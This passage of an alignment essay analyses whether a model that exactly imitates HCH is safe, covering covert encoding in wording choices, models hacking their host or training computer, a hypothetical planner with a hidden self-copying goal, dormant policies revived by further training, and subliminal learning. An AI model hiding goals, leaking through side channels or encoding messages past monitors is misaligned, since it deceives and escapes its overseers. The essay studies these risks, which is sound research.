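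The condition also stops a model from sending messages through its wording. Suppose Hugh is equally likely to write "yes" or "yes, it is", and a report contains twenty such free choices. A model could use them to encode any one of 2²⁰ (about a million) messages. If it scrambled the messages well, each wording would still appear half the time, and only a reader with the key would notice them. Lukas argued that a model which answers every scientific question correctly has no "wiggle room" to work against its users, because any change to an answer would make it wrong. His argument works when each question has one correct answer. When answers are random, the model has some wiggle room in how it chooses them, unless the definition rules that out as well.

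A person, a starting state, a time limit, a set of instructions, and a rule that ends every chain of questions together determine an HCH tree. For the argument to work, the model must be exactly equivalent to that tree, meaning that it gives every answer to every question with the same probability as the tree, whatever else is true when someone asks. A frozen model that matches the tree on each question separately also meets this definition if its calls share no memory, have no access to outside events, and draw independent random numbers. These conditions depend on how a computer runs the model, so someone who only reads one answer at a time can't check them.

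### What a computer does besides answering

So far, the definition covers only text, so a second model could hack the operating system and then answer exactly as the first does. The commenter Ofer raised this objection to Hubinger, and added that the second model could instead commit "mind crimes", computations that are morally wrong in themselves, such as simulating a person in such detail that the simulation suffers.

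Hubinger had stated his definition in terms of functions. In mathematics, a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so Ofer's two models are the same function, even though one of them attacks the computer. Lukas found it unclear how the definition applied to microscope AI, since being outer aligned at optimum only constrains a model's inputs and outputs. In microscope AI, people study a model's internals to learn what it has learned, and don't use its answers.

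Hubinger replied that every channel counts as output, which makes Ofer's two models different functions. Another participant asked about a model that uses a security hole in its training software to hack its own loss. Hubinger said he would call this a failure of outer alignment, since he counted the ways to hack a loss as part of its specification.

Hubinger's reply doesn't fix the three-premise argument about exact copies. That argument assumes that HCH and the model have the same outputs and that safety depends only on those outputs, so both premises have to use "output" in the same sense.

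If "outputs" means only the text of the answers, a model on a chip could in principle match HCH, as premise 2 requires. But then premise 3 is false, because Ofer's second model gives the same text and may also wreck the computer it runs on, so its safety depends on more than its answers.

If the outputs include every effect on the world, premise 3 becomes much more plausible, but premise 2 can't be true. The ten-level tree takes up to ten days to reply when everyone works in parallel, whereas a chip might take seconds. The chip could wait ten days, but it would also have to give off as much heat as the more than a billion people in the tree, who produce about 100 watts each, or some 111 gigawatts in total. It's also unclear what it would mean for a chip to use the same amount of memory as a tree of people. If the machine on Hugh's desk is instead treated as imaginary and using no power, a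 chip still can't match it, because every chip uses some power.

One compromise is to list the channels that matter. The developers might count network traffic and changes to files, specify that HCH produces neither, and require the same of the model. They could deal with timing by releasing every answer after exactly ten seconds. This is sensible engineering, and if the model can run commands, its commands should count as answers and be compared with those of a Hugh who has the same access. But exact imitation was attractive mainly because nobody had to list every harmful extra behavior, and the compromise gives that up. Yudkowsky's cube-solving program that uses the computer's memory as a radio transmitter would get past any list that left out radio.

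Ofer noted that his objection may not apply to a loss that depends on more than the output, such as one with a regularisation term, which penalises some property of the model itself. Developers could penalise the time or memory the model uses, but they would still have to know which properties to penalise. A penalty might also make training favour a model that imitates HCH slightly less well but uses less time or memory, and then the best-scoring model would no longer be an exact match.

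Hubinger's wide function can still serve his own purpose, which was to compare training objectives. When another commenter pointed out that the definition should be relative to some class of models, he agreed and said that his class, all functions, was "obviously too large". But it is a mistake to apply the same idealised definition to a chip in a data centre and conclude that its internals can't matter.

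The argument therefore also needs the premise that the model affects the world only through its answers. If that is true, developers can keep the narrow meaning of "answer", which makes premise 2 possible at least in principle. An exact copy would then give safe answers and have no other way to harm anyone outside the computer.

### What supports the separate premise

Evidence for this premise has to come from how the system runs, because Ofer's two models would do equally well on any comparison of answers. A plain neural network without tools is a long series of multiplications and additions, and separate software turns the final numbers into text. If the series is the same for every question, the time and power it uses vary little. For such a network to attack the operating system, its numbers would have to trigger a bug in the software that runs them. So Ofer's second model is easy to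 write as an ordinary program, but if the surrounding software is sound, it may not exist among networks of this kind.

The premise also has to hold during training. In a later exchange in *All of Ofer's Comments + Replies*, Ofer described a model that hacks the computer it is being trained on, causing that computer to do catastrophic things over its internet connection. Exact equivalence at the end of training would not prevent this.

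He also asked Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, how likely it was that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would come only after deployment. Shah said 95%, but added that he should probably lower this a bit because he hadn't thought about it very hard. He expected less monitoring after deployment, when he thought more than 99% of all inputs would arrive. On his view, most of the risk that a model acts outside its answers would also come after deployment, but this is one researcher's quick guess about AI systems in general.

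Even a complete list of output channels would not cover mind crimes, because a simulated person could suffer inside the model's computation without any signal leaving the chip. The researcher Alex Turner noted, in a discussion with Ofer about whether AI systems that seek power must end up harming people, that a system could still hurt people "in a sense" by using its computing power to simulate and torture them.

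A model could wrong someone through the computation it uses to match HCH. One way to give HCH's answers would be to simulate the whole tree, which for the ten-level version would mean more than a billion simulated people who each live for a day. If these people can have experiences, and either their days are bad or ending their lives is wrong, then a model that simulates the tree does something terrible each time it answers. A model that gives identical answers through an unrecognisable shortcut may do nothing wrong. Anyone who wants "safe" to cover this must also assume that the model's computation wrongs nobody, and only facts about the internals could support that assumption.

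### Why an inner goal makes leaks more dangerous

A model can have side effects without having a goal. Every chip gives off heat and takes time to run a model, and a network could crash its software by accident. The imitation loss neither rewards nor penalises such effects unless they change the answers, so training on answers doesn't specifically train a model to use them.

Suppose a distilled model matches HCH exactly but has an inner goal about the world, such as copying itself onto other machines. It can't pursue the goal through its answers, because any answer that served the goal better than HCH's would break the match. The goal could still give it a reason to use the only means left, which are those the comparison ignores, such as timing, power use, and software bugs.

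This changes how much a small leak matters. Suppose a bug gives a network control of the computer if a certain 64-bit number comes up at a certain point in the calculation, and two models have given the same answers up to that point. If one model produces such numbers at random, it would hit the right one about once in 18 billion billion tries. If the other is searching for a way out, and its internals represent how the software works, it might produce the number on purpose at the first opportunity.

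A model without an inner goal could still cause harm by triggering the bug by accident, and a model with one might cause none, either because it finds nothing to exploit or because its goal concerns only the text of its next answer. How much developers need to know about a model's goals depends on how well they have sealed the computer, including against the model changing its own weights. If they could prove that nothing except answers gets out, a hidden goal would give the model no extra way to harm people outside the machine. Without such a proof, two models with identical answers can carry very different risks, depending on what their computations are searching for.

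## Whether identical answers imply identical motives

The worry about leaks depends on two models being able to give the same answers while pursuing different goals. If that were impossible, a model that exactly matched HCH would share the goals of the people in the tree, and developers would get aligned motives along with safe answers. Three hypothetical imitators help to test this. Each exactly matches the same HCH tree, so when a user asks whether to close a port on a server, all three give each possible answer with the same probability as the tree.

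- The simulation runs the whole tree inside a computer, with a simulated Hugh at every desk.
- The lookup-table imitator stores HCH's answer to every question and only retrieves it. Where Hugh's answers vary, it stores the probabilities and draws a random number.
- The planner has an inner goal of its own, such as getting copies of itself onto as many machines as possible. It works out what HCH would answer, compares what the possible answers would lead to, and for some reason always gives HCH's.

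If identical answers implied identical motives, and the people in the tree were trying to help, all three would be trying to help the user. But the table doesn't seem to be trying to do anything, and the planner is trying to do something else. Philosophers argued about similar cases long before HCH was proposed.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to attack the view that having a mind is just a matter of behaving in the right way. He defended psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every actual and hypothetical circumstance even though only one is intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being especially clever.

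Block started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for, say, an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Since a machine might pass by luck, Block required a disposition to pass instead. Judges are also easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock reply. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

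Block therefore left out the judge and granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds. Conversational intelligence would then be the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", including those the questioner never typed. Premise 2 covers every possible question for much the same reason, since a match on a few well-chosen questions would prove little.

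Block then described a machine that meets this definition. A typist can produce only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour. A very large team picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one side's remarks are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team imagines a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and writes what she might say.

Block's machine stores strings of sentences, each of which is a sensible conversation. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds all the strings that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that string's second sentence. When the questioner replies, the machine looks for strings that begin with those three sentences, and it continues like this until the hour is up. Its replies are always sensible, but Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

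Block's team only has to make the replies sensible, which is easier than matching a particular person. Block added that the team could instead use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. A lookup table that imitates HCH needs this stricter version, because its entries must be what the tree would write. The table also needs a maximum question length, or it would be infinite.

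Block's conclusion is about thought and doesn't directly cover motives. To try to help someone, a system needs something like a preference for one outcome over another. Block says in a footnote that his machine has no mental states, which would rule out preferences. If he is right, the lookup-table imitator isn't trying to help or harm the user, even though all its answers are those of people who were trying to help.

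### Objections to the table

The most obvious objection is the size of the table. Block took an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) calculated the size of a giant lookup table (GLUT) for a much smaller case than HCH. A table covering conversations of twenty remarks, with ten words per remark and the 850-word vocabulary of Basic English, needs 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries (850²⁰⁰, with one factor of 850 for each word). HCH's table would be larger still, because a single thousand-word question in the same vocabulary could take about 10²⁹²⁹ forms.

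Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents claimed to say what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. He also suggested ways to shrink the table, such as using Basic English, storing shared openings only once, and only having to match an ordinary person who gets bored and changes the subject. He admitted that these tricks only postpone the explosion in size, and a model that must match HCH exactly can make less use of them.

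This reply works against the claim that identical answers must come with identical motives, but not against the weaker claim that any model small enough to build would share HCH's motives if it gave HCH's answers. The table is too large to build, so it isn't a counterexample to the weaker claim, but the planner might be.

Another critic might say that any intelligent machine owes its intelligence to its programmers, so Block's argument would rule out intelligence in every machine. Block answered that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence. But if his table produces a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun for that exact conversation.

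Block answered the charge that he was just giving "intelligent" a new meaning by telling a story that a friend assured him was true. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the two are playing each other. Jones looks like a genius, but people who learn his method can stop calling him one without changing what the word means.

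Block also denied that psychologism would make people prejudiced against minds unlike their own. If Martians had sent us good journal articles and films for years, it would be crude to call them unintelligent because their brains processed information differently. He ruled out only very simple steps applied to an enormous memory, and admitted that he couldn't say exactly what "richness" the table lacks. A distilled model that reached HCH's answers by an unrecognisable shortcut would have neither Hugh's brain nor a complete table, so his argument doesn't settle whether such a model thinks, let alone what it is trying to do.

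Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process. He takes the example to support some version of behaviourism and cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

The implication for HCH depends on what counts as linguistic behaviour. If a careful reader could find the fault in the machine's text, a table that exactly matches HCH has the fault only if HCH does. A behaviourist would then have no reason to deny that the table has whatever motives HCH's answers display.

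Linguistic behaviour could also include more than text, such as whether a speaker acts on what she says. Someone who says the port is dangerous will usually close it if she can, but the table only returns the next entry. If motives depend on behaviour in this wider sense, two systems can give identical answers and still differ in motive.

### Where the table came from

Writing about consciousness rather than goals, Yudkowsky accepted that a giant lookup table (GLUT) has no inner life, but thought that philosophers were leaving out its origin. A table that reproduces a person's every response is extraordinarily improbable, so he asked, "Where did the GLUT come from?"

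The obvious way to fill a lookup table with a person's answers is to take a complete description of their brain and compute its response to every possible input. The table's talk about consciousness would then come from a conscious person, like the talk that comes out of a mobile phone. Filling the table means running the brain through every possible input, including the painful ones, and for HCH it means running the tree for every possible question. If these simulations wrong the people simulated, the wrongs all happen before anyone asks the table a question, whereas a model that simulates people to produce its answers wrongs them each time it answers.

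Yudkowsky imagined a philosopher who tries to avoid this by generating tables at random. The philosopher then has to explain how he found the right table among all the wrong ones, and whatever process recognised it was probably conscious. If he drew the right one by pure luck, Yudkowsky thought the table "wouldn't be conscious". In that case, the improbability comes from the philosopher, who specified the lucky draw. Block had also considered a table made by cosmic accident and judged it just as unintelligent as the one his team wrote.

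Two systems can give identical answers without having the same motives. Asked to review a login page, the lookup-table imitator might return a patient explanation of a flaw. The people in the tree who wrote the explanation were patient, but the table isn't. It would give the same answers even if all of those people had died before anyone used it.

Knowing where a table came from helps to establish that it matches HCH. Developers have good reason to believe premise 2 if they know that someone filled the table by running HCH, but almost none if they found it on a disk and checked a thousand entries.

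Developers couldn't tell from an imitation loss whether their model is something like a lookup table, a simulation or a planner, because all three give the same probabilities and so get the same loss.

### Whether a simulation shares the motives of the people in it

The simulation is the most likely to share the motives of the people in the tree, but Block's answer to another objection makes even that uncertain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that the definition of intelligence also require a system to produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, which excludes the table. Block replied that this condition concerns internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism.

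Block then described machines that might meet the condition but arguably still don't think. One computes the paths of all the elementary particles in your body and moves a robot as your body would have moved. He thought that when you do philosophy, this machine is calculating paths to mimic you rather than doing philosophy.

In another case, a tiny person who speaks only Chinese sits inside the robot with a manual, in Chinese, describing how your mind works. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the person works out from the manual that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer.

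Block admitted that he had only sketched this case, and that intuitions about such creatures are too easy to manipulate to rely on. He also thought that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. The person with the manual is intelligent, but Block judged that the robot as a whole isn't, because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. This leaves open whether a simulation of Hugh's brain thinks if its parts affect one another as the real parts would.

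Even if every simulated Hugh wants to help, the model that runs them may not. Each Hugh's motive concerns the small question he is given, and perhaps nobody in the tree knows what the whole answer is for. If the simulated people have motives, those motives belong to a billion separate people, so saying that the model wants to help is something like saying that a company wants to help. That may be a reasonable way to talk, but identical answers don't establish that the model itself wants to help.

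### One answer from different motives

Block reviewed two older arguments against behaviourism that apply to the planner. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what a person does depends on several mental states at once. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one if you offer it, unless they think it is axle grease or would rather not owe you a favour. A behaviourist who tries to define the desire as a tendency to take ice creams has to mention beliefs and other desires too.

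Different combinations of mental states can produce the same behaviour. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but never show it. One can also imagine people who feel no pain but always behave as if they did. Block described two such combinations, pain with normal preferences and no pain with an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain.

Ned Block didn't think the perfect-actor argument against behaviorism worked for intelligence. A system that could perfectly pretend to be intelligent would apparently have to be intelligent already, so a system with "no intelligence and an overwhelming desire to seem intelligent" looks impossible. He therefore needed a different example, a lookup table that seems intelligent but has no desire to seem so.

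Goals are more like pain in this respect, because someone with one goal can act as though they had another. Hugh tells the user to close the port because he wants the server to be safe and believes that an open port would let intruders in. The planner gives the same advice because its goal is to have copies of itself everywhere, and it predicts that people will install a reliable model on more machines.

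The planner could easily match HCH's answers to a thousand questions. An exact match requires its goal and beliefs together to produce HCH's answer to every question, including those that most test its commitment to the imitation. Block's perfect actor never drops his pretence because his preferences give "infinite weight" to seeming to be in the state he is pretending to be in. If the pretence mattered to him only a finite amount, a big enough bribe would make him drop it. The planner must likewise keep giving HCH's answers whatever bribe a question offers.

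### How free the planner's goal is

Write V(a, q) for how well the planner's goal would fare, on average, if it gave answer a to question q, and write h for HCH's answer to q. A competent planner that cares only about its goal gives the answer with the highest V. Now suppose that for some question there is another answer, b, that serves the goal better:

V(b, q) > V(h, q)

If a planner correctly calculates that another answer would serve its goals better than HCH's answer h, and acts on that calculation, it doesn't give h and so doesn't exactly match HCH. So for every question, a planner that exactly matches HCH either has no answer that would serve its goals better than HCH's, has one but fails to notice it, or notices it and gives HCH's answer anyway.

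#### Departing never pays

For most questions, HCH's answers might serve the planner's goal of spreading copies of the model quite well. But a user could ask whether to delete every copy, and HCH might say yes when saying no would serve that goal better. Almost any goal about the outside world would conflict with HCH's answer to some question like this, because avoiding every conflict would require the planner's goal and Hugh's to favour the same answer to everything anyone could ask.

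Since an exact copy never defects, a planner that matches HCH also can't count on a later betrayal to make good behaviour worthwhile now.

Random answers make the requirement stricter. If HCH misses a flaw in a piece of code 1% of the time, the planner must also approve the code exactly 1% of the time. A planner that always picks the best answer for its goal will give both answers only if they serve that goal equally well. The same must hold for all the answers that Hugh might write to any given question, including those that differ only in wording.

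A planner might have a reason to copy HCH's 1% approval rate if its goal depended on passing as HCH and someone were counting approvals. But nobody will ask most possible questions more than once, so there would usually be no repeated answers to count.

Very few goals meet these demands. One is to give the answers HCH would give, with the right probabilities, as an end in itself. A planner with this goal doesn't share Hugh's goal of keeping the server safe, but no question can make it act against him. Hubinger called this kind of model myopic.

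Another kind is a goal that no answer can affect, such as wanting a distant galaxy to contain an even number of stars. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants some can't be distinguished from one that wanders at random. In the paper's other example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

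A planner that cares only about the distant galaxy is in the same position as the mouse. Its goal gives it no reason to depart from HCH's answers, but also no reason to prefer them to nonsense. Something other than the goal must therefore explain why it chooses HCH's answer from among all the answers that serve the goal equally well.

#### The planner fails to notice

The planner might have a goal that a different answer would serve better but never realize it. For example, it might treat every question as a test. If a user asked whether to delete all copies of the model, it would assume that the developers were watching and say yes, as HCH would, even when the question was not a test.

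There is a limit to how blind an exact copy can be. A user could ask it, "If a program wanted to spread to other machines, which of these two answers should it give?" If the people in the tree could and would answer correctly, the copy must too. So the model can work out the fact that the planner needs to notice its opportunity, at least when asked. The planner could stay blind only if a barrier kept it from using what the question-answering part of the model could work out.

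Such a barrier is possible, since people often give others good advice that they fail to apply to themselves. But developers shouldn't count on a planner being as capable as HCH at everything except recognising its own interests. If Hugh would refuse to answer questions of that kind, the copy could match him by refusing too, without working out the answer.

#### The planner holds to imitation regardless

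In the remaining case, the planner recognises that another answer would serve its goal better but still gives HCH's, because some rule or stronger preference overrides the goal. The goal is real in the sense that the planner would act on it without that rule or preference, but it has no influence where it would favour a different answer from HCH's.

In all three cases, a planner that exactly matches HCH can have a goal that Hugh doesn't share, as long as that goal never makes its answers differ from HCH's. The goal can still matter through channels other than answers. A separate issue is whether training would produce such a planner or one whose answers differ from HCH's on some rare question.

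### Whether staying in character is enough

In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), two invented characters, the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia, argue about whether an imitator's motives matter if its behaviour is right. Doomimir compares a language model to an alien actress playing a drunk. To predict what people will say in a bar, she has to know what drunk people know, but being drunk herself would only get in the way. Likewise, he says, predicting what nice people do isn't the same as being nice.

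Simplicia asks why the same argument doesn't prove that a network that predicts the answers to arithmetic problems isn't doing arithmetic. Her example is addition on a clock face, where 10 plus 4 makes 2. Researchers found that one network learned to place the numbers on a circle and use trigonometry to count around it. A network with a slightly different design learned to use the midpoint between the two numbers instead. On a twelve-hour clock, pairs that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4 or 11 and 7, have midpoints on the line from 3 to 9, so the line a midpoint falls on gives the answer.

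The two networks compute the same function by different methods, and nobody would say that one of them is only pretending to add. Doomimir replies that arithmetic is a special case because it consists only of knowing the answers, whereas being nice involves more than knowing what a nice person would do.

Simplicia responds that for safety we only need the AI to compute nice behaviour. We don't care whether an actress playing a drunk is really drunk, she says, "as long as she stays in character". Doomimir answers that a con man may repay a five-dollar loan only to win your trust, so the repayment doesn't make it safe to lend him more. Simplicia accepts that deception could become a real problem, but insists that a mismatch between the actress and her role has to show up in behaviour under some conditions.

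If the match is exact, Simplicia's standard is enough for safe answers. An actress who stays in character on every possible question is like a con man who repays every loan, however large, even when he could vanish with the money. Lenders would lose nothing to him, whatever he was thinking. Doomimir's point is that a lender who has seen only the five-dollar loan repaid doesn't know what kind of borrower they have, just as a developer who has seen only the answers to training questions doesn't know what kind of model they have.

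The characters also disagree about whether there is an actress at all. Doomimir thinks a powerful AI will contain a model of a nice person and use it to get approval, without that model ever controlling the AI. He compares this to your beliefs about what your boss wants, which don't take over your brain. Simplicia replies that a language model is itself the model of text, not an agent that has one.

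In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a sequel, Simplicia guesses that the simplest function that predicts the next word of web text is just a predictor, not a schemer that makes its predictions come true by producing text that is easy to predict. Davis later wrote that he was more willing to let Simplicia represent his own views in this dialogue than in any other in the series. Her guess is about what training finds, so it isn't evidence that a planner giving the same answers couldn't exist.

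### Goals defined by behaviour or by inner causes

Whether the three imitators have different goals depends partly on what a goal is. Some theories define goals by behaviour. On one such definition, which Rajcic and Søgaard examine, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal predicts what it does. If only answers count as behaviour, the simulation, the table and the planner are equally directed at any given goal, so they share whatever motives HCH's answers express. Other theories define a goal as an internal state that guides what the system does. On these theories, the simulated people have Hugh's motives if the simulation reproduces the causes inside his brain, the table has no goal because nothing in it guides it towards an outcome, and the planner has whatever goal drives its calculations, even if some rule keeps that goal from changing its answers.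 Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either approach can measure goals objectively.

Judging the answers doesn't require choosing between these theories. When a user asks the lookup-table imitator about the port, it retrieves what the tree would have written, so if HCH is safe, the answer does no harm. On the behavioural theory, the table's motives match HCH's only because the theory defines motives by behaviour. On the causal theory, the table has no motives, but its answer is the same. Exact equivalence therefore doesn't imply a shared motive in the sense of a shared inner cause, and a model can give safe answers without one.

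## What happens when an exactly matching model is trained further

Exact equivalence to HCH holds for a particular set of weights, but developers rarely leave those weights unchanged for long. They train the model further to correct a fault, add a skill or build the next model. Two models that give identical answers can have different weights, so the same further training can make their answers differ.

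### One training step, two results

The smallest example needs only two weights. Let a model answer a number x with

f(x) = a·b·x

and set (a, b) to (1, 1) in one copy and (2, 0.5) in another. The product is 1 both times, so both copies answer every x with x itself. They are exactly equivalent.

Both copies are now trained to answer 0 when asked about 1. The loss is ½f(1)², and training moves each weight by 0.1 times the slope of the loss, in the direction that lowers it. The slope is f(1)·b for weight a and f(1)·a for weight b.

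- In the (1, 1) copy both slopes are 1. Both weights drop to 0.9, and f(1) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- In the (2, 0.5) copy the slopes are 0.5 and 2. The weights become 1.95 and 0.3, and f(1) becomes 1.95 × 0.3 = 0.585.

The step lowers f(1) by roughly 0.1 × (a² + b²), which is 0.2 for one copy and 0.425 for the other. The answers depend only on the product of the weights, so no question could have revealed the sum of their squares. Large networks can also give the same answers with different weights. Many contain units that pass on positive numbers and block negative ones. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it changes no answer, but it changes how the network responds to training.

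With more steps, both copies would end up answering 0, though at different speeds. If a model handles more than one kind of question, its copies can also end up giving different answers. Let f(x, y) = a·b·x + m·n·y, with all four weights at 1 in one copy, and (a, b) = (2, 0.5) with m = n = 1 in the other. Both answer x + y. Developers then train both on the single question (1, 1), in very small steps, until the answer falls from 2 to 1. The copy that started with equal weights now answers 0.5x + 0.5y, and the other answers about 0.30x + 0.70y. Both fit the new training data perfectly, but they disagree on every question where x and y differ.

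### A policy that no answer shows

In those examples the copies differ only in how they store the same simple rule. A model could also contain a whole second way of answering. Let

f(x) = g(x) + c·h(x)

where g(x) is HCH's answer, h(x) comes from a different policy, and the weight c is 0. The model matches HCH exactly, whatever h is, because every answer multiplies h by zero.

Suppose the developers now train the model towards a new target t(x), with loss ½(f(x) − t(x))². While c is 0, the slope of the loss with respect to c is

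(g(x) − t(x))·h(x)

If the target is still HCH's answer, the slope is zero and c doesn't change, and c also doesn't change if h gives 0 on the training question. Otherwise c moves towards h if h points the same way as the correction, and away from h if it points the opposite way.

For instance, suppose each answer is the number of minutes a server port should stay open. HCH's answer for routine maintenance is 30, and the developers decide that 31 would be better. On this question h is 2, so the slope is (30 − 31) × 2 = −2, and a step of size 0.1 moves c from 0 to 0.2. If nothing else in the model changes, the maintenance answer rises to 30.4, which is closer to what the developers want. But suppose that for the customer database, a question that was not in the training data, HCH's answer is 0 and h is 600. The same step raises the model's answer there from 0 to 120 minutes.

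While c is 0, training doesn't change the weights inside h either, because their slopes contain c as a factor, so the unused policy stays as it is. One exception is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step and would slowly erase h.

Further training can move c away from zero even when the model is trained on HCH's own answers. If Hugh's answers vary, the developers train on samples of them. At an exact match, the updates from these samples average to zero, but each one can still change c, so c fluctuates around zero. More training brings it back only if the data include questions where h would affect the answer.

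A real network has no single weight like c, and a hidden policy would probably share many weights with the rest of the model. The planner with a rival goal has the same structure on a larger scale, since it gives HCH's answers only because some rule overrides its goal. Training that weakened this rule, even while fixing something unrelated, could let the goal affect the answers.

### From one round of amplification to the next

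Iterated amplification relies on further training. Suppose M(n−1) exactly matches T(n−1), the tree of depth n−1, and the developers continue training the same weights to make the next model. The new targets are the answers of the deeper tree T(n), which differ from the old ones wherever an extra level of help changes what the person writes. On those questions the correction isn't zero, so c changes unless h is zero there.

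If a round of training doesn't change c, h stays intact, and a later round with different corrections may then make h affect the answers. Training on every possible question would force the model back to the tree's answers, but a real round covers only a sample of questions, so the unused parts of the old model help determine what the new one does on the rest. Christiano and colleagues trained one model continuously in their toy experiments, so their set-up carried everything forward.

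Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this, although their subject was removing dangerous skills from language models, not amplification. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens (word fragments) of English and a billion of Korean. They also trained an "oracle" of the same design on only the English, so it never learned Korean.

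They then trained two students to copy the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' losses fell towards zero, and Lee and colleagues called the students' agreement with the oracle effectively perfect. On Korean text, both students therefore behaved like a model that had never learned the language.

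Finally, they trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training. They tried ten step sizes and recorded the fastest relearning at each point. The student that started from the bilingual weights recovered Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The pattern was the same in a second version with 300 million weights, where the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

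These students matched the oracle closely on sampled text, but their loss was not exactly zero. The student with the bilingual weights may have kept a faint trace of Korean in its answers, which an exact match would have removed. But an exact match wouldn't have had to remove the Korean from its weights, just as c = 0 doesn't remove h. The algebra already proves that exactly matching models can respond differently to training. Lee and colleagues also found that ordinary training produces closely matching models that respond very differently to further training, and that the starting weights account for the difference.

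### What fresh weights cost

Developers could therefore start every round from random weights. A new network contains no leftover policy from the previous model, and the student with random weights behaved consistently with this. However, each new network would have to relearn everything the old one could do.

It also needs far more text than people could write for it. In the ten-round example of amplification, each round had 10,000 training answers. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 10 million tokens per round, a hundredth of what the small English-only oracle was trained on. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as the web or the previous model.

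Lee and colleagues also tried an intermediate method called UNDO. They trained a model to suppress an unwanted skill, mixed its weights with random noise, and then trained the noisy model to copy the suppressed model's answers. Copying restores skills that appear in those answers but does little to restore skills that never do. Adding more noise made the unwanted skill harder to relearn, but the repair required more computation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and UNDO used 60 to 80% of the computation.

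The results were less clear when Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights. UNDO made that knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspected that they had repaired the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training.

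An option that takes less compute is to start every round from the same model, pretrained on web text, instead of the previous round's model. Leftovers then can't build up by passing directly from one round's model to the next. But each round still begins with whatever abilities and habits the pretrained model learned from web text. Successive models also share a starting point, which matters because leftovers can also pass between rounds through the training data.

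### What passes through the data

The person consults the previous model before answering, so that model helps write the next model's training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model's traits can pass to another model through data that seem unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental design in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. The student is then more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

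Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models built from the same base model but not from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls*.

#### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a much simpler setting, with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognize digits, with no training on its extra outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher did and learns only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

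In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) reran this experiment 100 times. Although the student had never trained on a picture of a digit, it classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain this by looking at a single training step. In a simplified version with one extra output, u is the list of slopes of that output with respect to each weight, and v is the list of slopes of the digit loss, both at the shared starting point. The product u·v (the lists multiplied entry by entry, then summed) measures how much a change in the weights that raises one also raises the other.

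1. The teacher takes a step of size α on the digit task, which changes its weights by −αv. Its extra output changes by about −α(u·v).
2. The student, still at the starting point, takes a step of size β to copy that change. Its weights change by −αβ(u·v)u.
3. The student's digit loss therefore changes by about

−αβ(u·v)²

A square can't be negative, so the student's digit loss falls or stays level, even though the student sees only noise. If the student starts from different weights, it has its own slopes u′ and v′, and the square becomes (u·v)(u′·v′), a product of two unrelated numbers, either of which can be negative. The two models' extra outputs also disagree from the beginning. Nothing then makes copying improve the student's digit reading.

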